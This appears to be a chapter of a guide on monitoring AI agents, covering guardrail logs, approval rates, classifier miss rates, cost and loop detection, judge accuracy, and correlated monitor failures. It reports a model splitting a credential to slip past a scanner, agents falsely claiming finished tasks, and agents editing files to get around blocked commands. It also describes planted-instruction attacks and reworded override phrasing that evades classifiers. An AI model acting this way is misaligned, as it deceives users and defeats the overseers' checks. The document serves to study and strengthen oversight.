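| Threshold moved | 4,000 | 200 | 0.90 | Tool calls: payments follow texts that the check would have blocked last week |

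A log of triggers alone shows 50 triggers in every case. If the shop also logs passes, it can detect a disabled check from the drop in texts checked, and a changed threshold from the threshold field. Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock*, the guide to a monitoring product, lists the number of guardrail invocations among the metrics the product collects, so users can calculate the share of checks that trigger.

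Even in a complete guardrail log, a drop in attacks can look the same as a change in their wording. If attackers replace "ignore your rules" with "as agreed with your manager", the classifier may give the new texts the same low scores it gives honest ones. Rerunning last month's attacks wouldn't show which had happened, because the classifier would still catch the old wording. The shop has to read a sample of the texts that passed or look at another layer, such as the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning keeps citing approvals that exist only in customers' emails, the attacks haven't stopped.

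### How often people approve

Human approval may not be a reliable guardrail, even though people know what they want the agent to do. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97% by its count of August 2026. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

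Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts.

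Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Programmers may look harder at commands that could delete their own files. Still, the drop within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

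Tired users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". These rules reduce the number of prompts and refusals in the log without making the agent safer, so auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

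### Measured error rates

Auto mode has the widest range of published tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. The table also includes Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex.

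| Guardrail | Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real work by Anthropic's staff | 17% of 52 actions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Auto mode | Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | Apollo's attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Ji's ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% | Not reported |
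| Auto mode | Ji's ambiguous requests, actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Auto-review | Planted instructions, three main types of attack | 0.7% | Not reported |

The last false-alarm figure assumes that the users were right to approve, which Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

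The miss rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different cases. Apollo's attacks are meant to do harm, while the right decision on Ji's requests depends on how much the user allowed. Anthropic found the same weakness on its own traffic. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the repository's history. In a more extreme case from *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege agents' defences leave open, auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put their test instruction in the user's message.

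Auto mode also allows edits to project files without running the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something in Ji and colleagues' test. When the usual command for a cleanup wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same effect. The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A guardrail can also fail when it is used in the wrong place. *Parallax* (2026) tested a classifier that had learned to recognize hidden instructions in text. When the system applied this classifier to all of the agent's actions, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks by labelling ordinary file writes and emails, with full confidence, as attacks. The system blocked none of the 50 when it sent the affected types of action to a language model instead.

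Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the guardrail than it appears, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks bypassed. The Codex results show more clearly what a guardrail adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented roughly two thirds of them. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode in small samples in August 2026.

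### Single actions and known categories

Critics object that most guardrails judge one action at a time against a list of known dangers. An agent can still do harm through steps that each look acceptable, or in a way that nobody listed. A guardrail can also misjudge a single action if it checks only the action's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for clearing out old build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

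Wu and colleagues measured this weakness with two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 development tasks with risks such as leaked passwords. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command. The last row shows their own system, Caper.

| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
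|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE (fixed rules, plus a model for doubtful cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

TS-Guard blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and in the same share of their harmless counterparts, so its verdicts did not help identify the hidden harm. The auto mode row describes the design more than the product, because the researchers used a different company's model for the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier.

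One reply from people who favor guardrails is to judge an action by its effects, as Caper does. It takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment, disconnects the environment from the network and runs the command. It then gives a model a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If these effects fit the user's request, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The report greatly reduces false alarms. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The median decision took 3.2 seconds.

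A program could evade Caper by detecting the test environment or delaying its harm, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who adapts to Caper. The method also works only for effects that the snapshot can reverse, so the refund shop can't use it to try out payments.

A second reply is to extend the check to the whole run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's models split an access credential into two pieces to get past a scanner. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor but gave no rates.

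A rule can guard against unknown dangers by listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. OpenAI's network policy for Codex requires approval for any unfamiliar domain, so it doesn't depend on detecting malicious ones. This approach works well when the list of legitimate destinations or tools is short. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes and runs its own programs, because nobody can list all the programs it might need.

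Developers of guardrails also accept that their guardrails will miss some misconduct. In the breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside Codex's sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can change, so Auto-review never examined them. A model that hides its intent could act inside the sandbox or make a request that looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also recommend monitoring the chain of thought. Anthropic agrees that the two methods complement each other, because an action classifier can catch a model whose reasoning conceals its aim, and a reasoning monitor can catch one whose actions look harmless.

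## The case for watching speed, cost and task success

Most guardrails work only if someone has thought of the danger beforehand. Operators prefer measurements that don't depend on this foresight. Every run takes time, uses tokens and ends in some result, so a company can measure all its runs, including those that fail in ways nobody expected. If the refund agent's average cost doubles overnight, staff know that something has changed and can start looking for the cause.

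These measurements are also easy to collect. Google Cloud, for example, calculates the number of model calls and total token use from traces it already collects. A few numbers per run take little storage and contain none of the customer's text. The CNCF team advises alerting on cost first and looking for the bug afterwards. In the team's experience, a sudden rise in cost almost always means a bug, such as a loop, a context that keeps growing or tasks sent to the wrong model.

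### The main measures

| Measure | Definition | Refund agent, ordinary week (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile latency | The time within which 95% of runs finish | 19 seconds |
| Tokens per run | All tokens the model reads and writes | 6,200 |
| Cost per run | Token charges plus any fees for tools | 4 cents |
| Steps per run | Passes through the agent loop | 4 |
| Tool error rate | Failed tool calls divided by all tool calls | 1% |
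| Retry rate | Calls that repeat a failed call, divided by all tool calls | 0.8% |
| Task success rate | Successful runs divided by all runs | 92% |

Operators use the 95th percentile because averages can hide slow runs. If 94 of 100 refunds take 11 seconds and 6 take 90 seconds, the average is only 15.7 seconds, but the 95th percentile is 90 seconds.

The cost of a run is

cost = Σᵢ (p_f · fᵢ + p_c · cᵢ + p_o · oᵢ) + t

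Here i runs over the model calls. For each call, f is the number of new input tokens, c is the number of cached input tokens (text the provider has already processed and charges less for) and o is the number of output tokens. Each p is a price, and t covers tool fees. Suppose the prices per million tokens are 5 dollars for new input, 50 cents for cached input and 25 dollars for output. A refund run with 2,800 new, 2,400 cached and 1,000 output tokens then costs 1.4 + 0.12 + 2.5 cents, or about 4 cents.

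Output makes up 16% of the tokens in this example but 62% of the bill. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, output was only 2.7% of the tokens that Kimi K3 processed but 51.1% of the cost. Cutting tokens can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing text. A shop that wants to control its spending should therefore track dollars as well as tokens.

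### What a loop looks like

Suppose an agent that traces lost parcels normally takes 12 steps. One day the carrier's system answers every query with "try again later", and the agent keeps retrying until it has taken 300 steps.

| | Normal run | Looping run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12 | 300 |
| Time | 33 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Input tokens | 57,000 | 23 million |
| Tool errors | 0 | 0 |

The tool error rate stays at zero because each query technically succeeds. Token use grows much faster than the number of steps because the model rereads the whole context at every step. If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the model has read 2,000n + 500 · n(n − 1)/2 tokens after n steps. In the looping run, the model takes 25 times as many steps as usual and reads about 400 times as many tokens. Caching makes the rereading cheaper but doesn't remove this growth.

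*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three defences. One is a hard cap on steps. With a cap of 50, the parcel agent would have read about 710,000 tokens instead of 23 million. Another is to compare tool calls: if aᵢ is the tool and arguments at step i, the software reports a loop when

hash(aᵢ) = hash(aⱼ) for some i < j with j − i ≤ W

where W is the number of steps it looks back. This rule raises a false alarm when an agent has good reason to repeat a call, for instance to check whether a program has finished compiling. It also misses an agent that changes one word of its query each time. The remaining defence, which checks whether anything has changed in the last k steps, can catch that agent.

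Checks for repeated tool calls can work in practice. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system for genetic analysis, when the model repeats a tool call, the software prompts it to write a summary. This happened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two times, the run reached the cap on calls.

Popular agent frameworks offer step limits, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them where they don't cover the loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a project whose code kept calling the model as long as its responses included requests for more web searches, with no limit on calls or time. They scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. Their scanner finds only loops visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that makes no progress for some other reason. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe another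 form of the problem, in which an agent repeatedly delegates work to further agents until the system reaches its depth limit or times out.

### How much variation is normal

CNCF's team also sends an alert when a session costs more than some multiple of the agent's recent average. The right multiple depends on how much ordinary runs vary. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times, and the most expensive run typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest.

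*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured a typical spread of ×1.34, which means that roughly two thirds of runs cost between the usual amount divided by 1.34 and that amount multiplied by 1.34. If the refund agent's costs varied this much and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 0.9% of ordinary runs would cost more than twice the usual amount. At 1,000 refunds a month, an alert set at twice the usual cost would give about nine false alarms a month, and one set at three times would give about one a year. The 30-fold cases suggest that extreme runs are more common than this curve implies, so the true numbers of false alarms would be higher.

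High cost is still a sign of trouble. Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found that they generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. In expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Operators can't easily set budgets in advance, though, because experts' difficulty ratings only weakly matched token use and the models' predictions of their own token use were too low. Past runs of the same kind of task are probably the best baseline.

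### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Software can measure time and cost directly, but someone has to decide what counts as success. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of deployed agents in which 74% of respondents had people check the results, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules. Many combined these methods.

Without paying reviewers, the refund shop can use customer outcomes, such as whether the customer writes again within a week. But Luo and Gao (2026) warn in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that explicit feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users. Feedback on refunds is also biased, since a customer who receives an improper refund is unlikely to complain. The shop can also use rules to check whether a payment exists and matches the order, which works well when it can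 specify the correct result in advance.

The shop can also have a second model judge whether each run succeeded. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) contains the task, the record of the run, and instructions to look for errors, explain the reasoning and end with TRUE or FALSE. The shop then reports the share of TRUE verdicts as its success rate.

### How often judges err

Luo and Gao, who work at Meta, audited such a judge on live customer conversations. They measured its net detection rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags minus the share of good cases it flags, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that flags both equally often scores 0. The judge scored −0.022 on detecting agent failures at the first audit, although it had been in production for more than a year and its separate parts had looked acceptable. After repeated audits and revisions, it reached 0.550. In a separate comparison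 on two agents, the judge was right about task completion in roughly 75% of conversations. Human reviewers were right in 68% for one agent and 75% for the other. Combining the reviewers and the judge raised accuracy to about 82% for both agents.

The judge's results depend heavily on its input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The models had 14 billion or 8 billion parameters.

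| Judge | Flagged: faults that leave the reply unchanged | Flagged: invented promises in the reply | Flagged: clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reads only request and reply | 34–76%, depending on the fault | 50% | 33% |
| 14B, told to check each step | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| 8B, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The 34–76% in the top row reflects no detection, because the judge received exactly the same text for a faulty run as for its clean original and flagged both equally often. If 5% of real runs were faulty, only 9% of this judge's alerts would be correct. Checking each step solved that problem, but the judge then missed most of the promises the agent had invented. It also did worse on faults that nobody had planted, flagging only 6 of the 13 runs that fixed rules had identified as faulty when a model drove the agent.

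Confident language can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed to have finished a task although the database showed otherwise. These runs made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Five judge models, all released in 2024 or 2025, tried to separate these runs from real successes, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing). A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83.

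Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in the judge's test set contained false claims, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10%. The classifier still does better on AUROC, which doesn't have this problem. But it needs labelled examples from each new domain, and its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

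### When success falls from 92% to 88%

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 368 of 400 runs one week and 352 of 400 the next. Its success rate has fallen from 92% to 88%. To see whether chance could explain this, the shop first combines the two weeks, which gives a success rate p of 90%. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/400)) = √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.005) ≈ 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. The drop divided by its standard error is z = 4/2.1, or about 1.9. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large, up or down, would still occur about 6% of the time. A shop that makes this comparison every week should expect about three such differences a year from chance alone. The drop is a reason to look further, but it is weak evidence by itself.

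The shop would need about 880 runs in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point drop at the usual 5% significance level. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tests designed for continuous checking, which limit false alarms and are meant to detect changes quickly.

Judge errors weaken the test further. Luo and Gao show that if a judge's error rates stay constant, the expected measured change is the true change multiplied by the net detection rate. If that rate is 0.55, a real drop of four points would appear as a drop of 2.2 points, with a z-score of about 1. If the judge itself changes, the measured success rate can change even if the agent doesn't.

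Splitting the runs by type can be more informative than waiting for more of them. Suppose 40 runs each week are damage claims, and successes among them fell from 37 to 21 while everything else stayed the same. Those 16 lost successes account for the whole four-point drop, but for damage claims alone z is 4.0, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found a similar pattern across model versions, with database and login code remaining stable while tasks with structured data got worse.

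Some changes don't affect error rates. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a team may take anywhere from a day to several weeks to notice an unannounced model change by a provider. It recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. Such substitutes for accuracy need testing too, because in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores for coherence and stability rose while accuracy fell.

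### Fast, cheap and wrong

The improper 480-dollar refund would not have triggered an alert on any of these measures. Misconduct can even improve the figures, because an agent that skips the eligibility check saves a step and one that pays every claim pleases customers. Operators should therefore investigate unexplained improvements as well as declines.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measured how many successful runs had broken the required procedure. Excluding those runs lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79% to 58% on retail tasks and from 60% to 44% on airline tasks. Checking only the final result would therefore have missed violations in about a quarter of GPT-5's successful runs. A language model identified the violations, and people who checked 150 of its judgments agreed with 89% of them.

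Operators reply that staff can use performance figures to decide where to look, then read detailed records to find out what happened. CNCF's team uses metrics for alerts and traces for debugging. Its software checks each finished trace for loops, high cost and tool errors, and people read only the sessions it flags. In the damage-claim example, the shop would have to read 19 failed runs instead of 400 mixed ones. The figures can also lead staff to a security problem they weren't looking for, as in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when an outage exposed a compromise.

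This reply holds only when a fault is common enough, or large enough, to noticeably change a metric. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a month, averaging 120 dollars with a standard deviation of 100. The monthly average then varies by about 3 dollars by chance. One extra refund of 480 dollars raises it by 36 cents, which is too small to notice against that variation. A hundred such refunds raise it by 33 dollars, but by then the shop has lost 48,000 dollars.

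## Whether several layers catch more than one

One improper refund of 480 dollars is too small to notice in a monthly average, but a memory log that records the source of each entry would expose it. Every layer has gaps that another might fill, so many engineers recommend keeping several. They call this defence in depth and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

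Layering safeguards helps less when they fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models safe, by argument rather than experiment, and tentatively concluded that many can fail in the same ways. They didn't examine monitors.

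Sceptics expect monitors to miss the same problems, while each one adds false alarms. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that using an unpredictable judge to oversee an unpredictable agent makes the instability worse. Whether adding monitors helps depends on how much their misses overlap and how many false alarms come with each additional problem caught.

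### The arithmetic of combined monitors

Suppose that out of 100 improper refunds at the shop, one monitor misses 20 and another misses 30. Staff investigate when either raises an alert, so the pair misses a refund only if both monitors miss it.

| Overlap between the misses | Refunds that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| What chance would produce (independent monitors) | 6 |
| Complete: the second catches nothing that the first misses | 20 |

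Independence means that the second monitor misses 30% of the refunds the first missed, just as it misses 30% of the others, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In general, if the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, the joint miss rate M satisfies

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ M ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The upper bound holds because the pair catches everything its better member catches. The lower bound is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, because the misses must then overlap. For n monitors, the upper bound is the smallest miss rate, and the lower bound is the sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

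Between the bounds, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the two monitors' misses:

M = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors have miss rates of 20% and 30%, they both miss 9.7% of cases when the correlation between their misses is 0.2, and 15.2% when it is 0.5. At a correlation of about 0.76, the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

Adding monitors can also increase false alarms, because one mistaken monitor is enough to cause an alert. If two independent monitors have false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, together they flag 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 2.98% of proper refunds. Even if the monitors aren't independent, the combined rate is at least the larger of the two rates and at most their sum, which here means between 2% and 3%.

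In a month with 10 improper refunds and 990 proper ones, the shop could expect these averages:

| Monitors | Improper refunds caught | Proper refunds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First alone (misses 20%, false alarms 1%) | 8 | 10 |
| Second alone (misses 30%, false alarms 2%) | 7 | 20 |
| Both, independent | 9.4 | 30 |
| Both, second catches nothing new | 8 | 20 to 30 |

The first monitor raises just over one false alarm per catch. Even an independent second monitor raises about 14 false alarms for each additional catch, because the first has already found the easy cases. That may be too many for an agent handling refunds that average 120 dollars, but acceptable for one that could delete a company's database.

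One noisy monitor can ruin a system that alerts whenever any of its monitors does. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless data, and such a system would flag at least as much if it included this detector. The shop could instead alert only when both monitors agree. If the monitors are independent, this would reduce false alarms to 0.02% but raise misses to 44%.

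### How similar the monitors' mistakes are

Studies of language models as judges suggest that independence is a poor assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

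n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ̄ is their average error correlation. For ten judges, the result is about 3.5. This describes the uncertainty in their average vote and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

More accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges doesn't necessarily help. A mixed group of eleven was equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

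These judges compared answers rather than watching agents, but *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found a similar pattern in monitors. Competent monitors agreed with one another much more than weak ones did, and a panel's advantage over its best member shrank as its members improved. Part of this is unavoidable, since a very good monitor leaves few mistakes for others to correct.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that both made errors in the same places, so using one after the other gained little.

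### Why monitors fail together

If a shop uses the same model as refund agent and monitor, and the agent misreads the policy on used goods, the monitor will probably misread it too. The same text may also mislead both. Evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. However, Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between three Gemini models (0.40) and strong models from different providers (0.42). Switching providers may also help less over time, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

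Monitors also fail together when they all read the same transcript. If the transcript contains a forged email, adding more monitors that read it gives no protection. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with an agent that proposes payments to suppliers. Each of four small models checked the payments against each of three sources (the invoice email, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal), making twelve monitors.

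A forged source reliably fooled only the monitors that read it. All twelve monitors also read the agent's written justification. Misleading text there didn't reliably make any of them approve a fraud, but it often made monitors block a correct payment, whichever of the three sources they read.

Zanolini therefore proposed approving a payment only if the approving monitors had read at least two different sources between them. On new test data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. Both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. Many of the correct payments were under attack, so both rules should block a smaller share of correct payments in an ordinary week.

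The study also tested a policy that let any single objection block a payment. With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as monitors, that policy blocked 31% of correct payments, while the two-source rule blocked none. The single-objection policy blocked correct payments because one forged source was enough to make the monitor reading it object.

One attack defeated the group of twelve small-model monitors. Only two monitors still approved a correct payment, and both read the invoice, so a system that accepted their approval would also have accepted a fraud based on a forged invoice. Adding a simple rule engine that compared the payment with the vendor record solved this for every attack in the study, because misleading text can't influence the rule engine. The result comes from one synthetic task and a single independent researcher, but accountants already use the same principle when they check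 a payment against records that the person requesting it doesn't control.

Layers that share a machine can also all fail at once. If the shop's agent, traces, memory log and guardrail log are on one server, a full disk can stop them all, and an agent with administrator rights can alter the records. As with tool-call logs, the remedies are to store the records on a separate machine and to check them against outside evidence, such as the payment company's statement.

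### Eight failures and five layers

The table below gives a judgment of what each layer would reveal about eight failures, assuming that the shop logs all five layers in full and a competent reader examines them.

| Failure | Chain of thought | Tool calls | Memory | Guardrail decisions | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer reported as success | Partly visible: the bad step may appear, but stated with confidence | Partly visible: results may contradict the reply | Invisible: the agent need not store anything false | Invisible: the reply breaks no rule | Partly visible: a judge or returning customer may notice |
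| Planted instruction in an email or web page | Partly visible: the agent may mention it or just obey | Visible: the trace has both the text and the odd action | Partly visible: only if the agent saves it | Partly visible: classifiers may miss new wording | Invisible: one extra call costs little |
| Excess permission | Invisible: the agent rarely discusses rights it isn't using | Partly visible: calls show rights used, not rights held | Invisible: notes don't set permissions | Partly visible: a pass shows the action was allowed, not that the task needed it | Invisible: unused rights cost nothing |
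| Unstated motive | Invisible: the text omits it | Partly visible: a bias may emerge over many runs | Invisible: the agent stores no note of it | Invisible: the action is permitted | Invisible: time and cost are normal |
| False note from an earlier run | Partly visible: the agent cites it as fact | Partly visible: the payment appears without its origin | Visible: the log names the source | Invisible: the payment meets the rule | Invisible: the run is normal |
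| Endless loop | Visible: the same plan recurs | Visible: similar calls repeat | Invisible: the agent saves nothing new | Partly visible: only if a rule limits steps | Visible: steps and tokens soar |
| Hidden effect of a command | Invisible: the agent doesn't know about it | Partly visible: the command appears, but its effect needs a kernel recorder | Invisible: the agent stores nothing | Partly visible: only if the check tests effects | Invisible: deleting a folder takes moments |
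| Harm built from permitted steps | Partly visible: the agent may write down its plan | Partly visible: only if someone reads the steps together | Partly visible: only if it stores intermediate results | Partly visible: an early block may hint at it | Invisible: such tasks are long anyway |

Five of the eight failures aren't fully visible in any single layer. To catch a wrong answer reported as success, a reader has to compare layers. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that the reply alone doesn't show what the agent did, while a record showing only that it used a tool leaves out the reasoning before the call and the effect after it. In the medical appointment case, someone would have to compare the reply "your appointment has been moved" with a trace that contains a cancellation and no new booking.

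Detecting excess permissions requires evidence from outside the run. The shop can compare the permissions it has given the agent with those the agent used in the past month. If the agent can issue gift cards but never has, the shop can remove that permission before anyone exploits it.

Unstated motives are the hardest for monitors to catch. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found some answers in which a looped model seemed to present a supplied solution as an independent check on its own work, without admitting that it had relied on that solution. Such an answer looks better than one with no check. If the refund agent approves claims to avoid bad ratings, more monitors on the same run would mainly add false alarms. The shop would do better to recheck the photos for a sample of refunds.

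### Joining the records

A reader can compare layers only if she can tell which records belong together. If every program writes the run's trace identifier into its own log, one search can collect them. For the coffee grinder refund, a search for run 964 could bring together these records:

| Record | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | "The rules say no photo under 200 dollars" | Run 964, span of the model call |
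| Tool call | Payment of 150 dollars | Run 964, span of the payment |
| Memory | Read of note 80 | Run 964 and note 80 |
| Guardrail decision | Score 0.55, threshold 0.60, allow | Run 964, span of the payment |
| Performance | 10 seconds, 4 cents | Run 964 |
| Payment company's statement | 150 dollars paid | Payment reference in the tool result |

The note's own identifier then leads back to run 118, where the false rule entered the store.

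Programs that the agent starts usually don't know the trace identifier, so kernel records must be linked to the agent's session in another way. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own process list. A recorder inside the container followed the first process and all its descendants, so every event in its log belonged to that session. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events came from the wrong session. The method doesn't cover agents that share a machine without separate containers, agents built into desktop programs, or long-running agents that started before the recorder.

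Shared identifiers don't guarantee that records mean the same thing. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that even records in the same format can differ in meaning. In the shop's trace, "success" might mean that the payment company accepted a request, while in the performance log it might mean that the customer didn't complain. Anyone who joins the logs has to check what each field means in each log.

Joining the layers can turn several weak signals into a strong one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of refunds are improper, and that 60% of improper refunds and 10% of proper ones rely on a note from an outside source. The note is then six times as common among improper refunds. Suppose also that a guardrail score above 0.50 is ten times as common among them. The note alone raises the probability that a refund is improper to 6%, and the score alone raises it to 9%. If the two signals are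 independent within each group, together they raise the odds from 1:99 to 60:99, a probability of 38%. The shop could alert staff only when both signals appear, even though neither justifies an alert alone. If the two signals usually occur together, the true probability is lower.

### What combined signals add in tests

King and colleagues tested this most directly. They recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent, some with planted attacks, and kept both the application's records (the prompt, the list of tools and the agent's transcript) and the kernel's. They tested ten detectors on each set of records alone and on both together. All ten did best with both sets when the kinds of attack were in the training data, and seven did when those kinds had been left out.

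The average AUROC across the ten detectors, for familiar attacks, shows where the gain came from:

| Attack | Application records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Misleading references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first case, the agent's transcript doesn't show that the secret was read or copied. In the second, all the harm is in the text, so the kernel records little. Manipulated preferences leave weak evidence in both the transcript and the kernel records, and combining the two works clearly better than using either alone.

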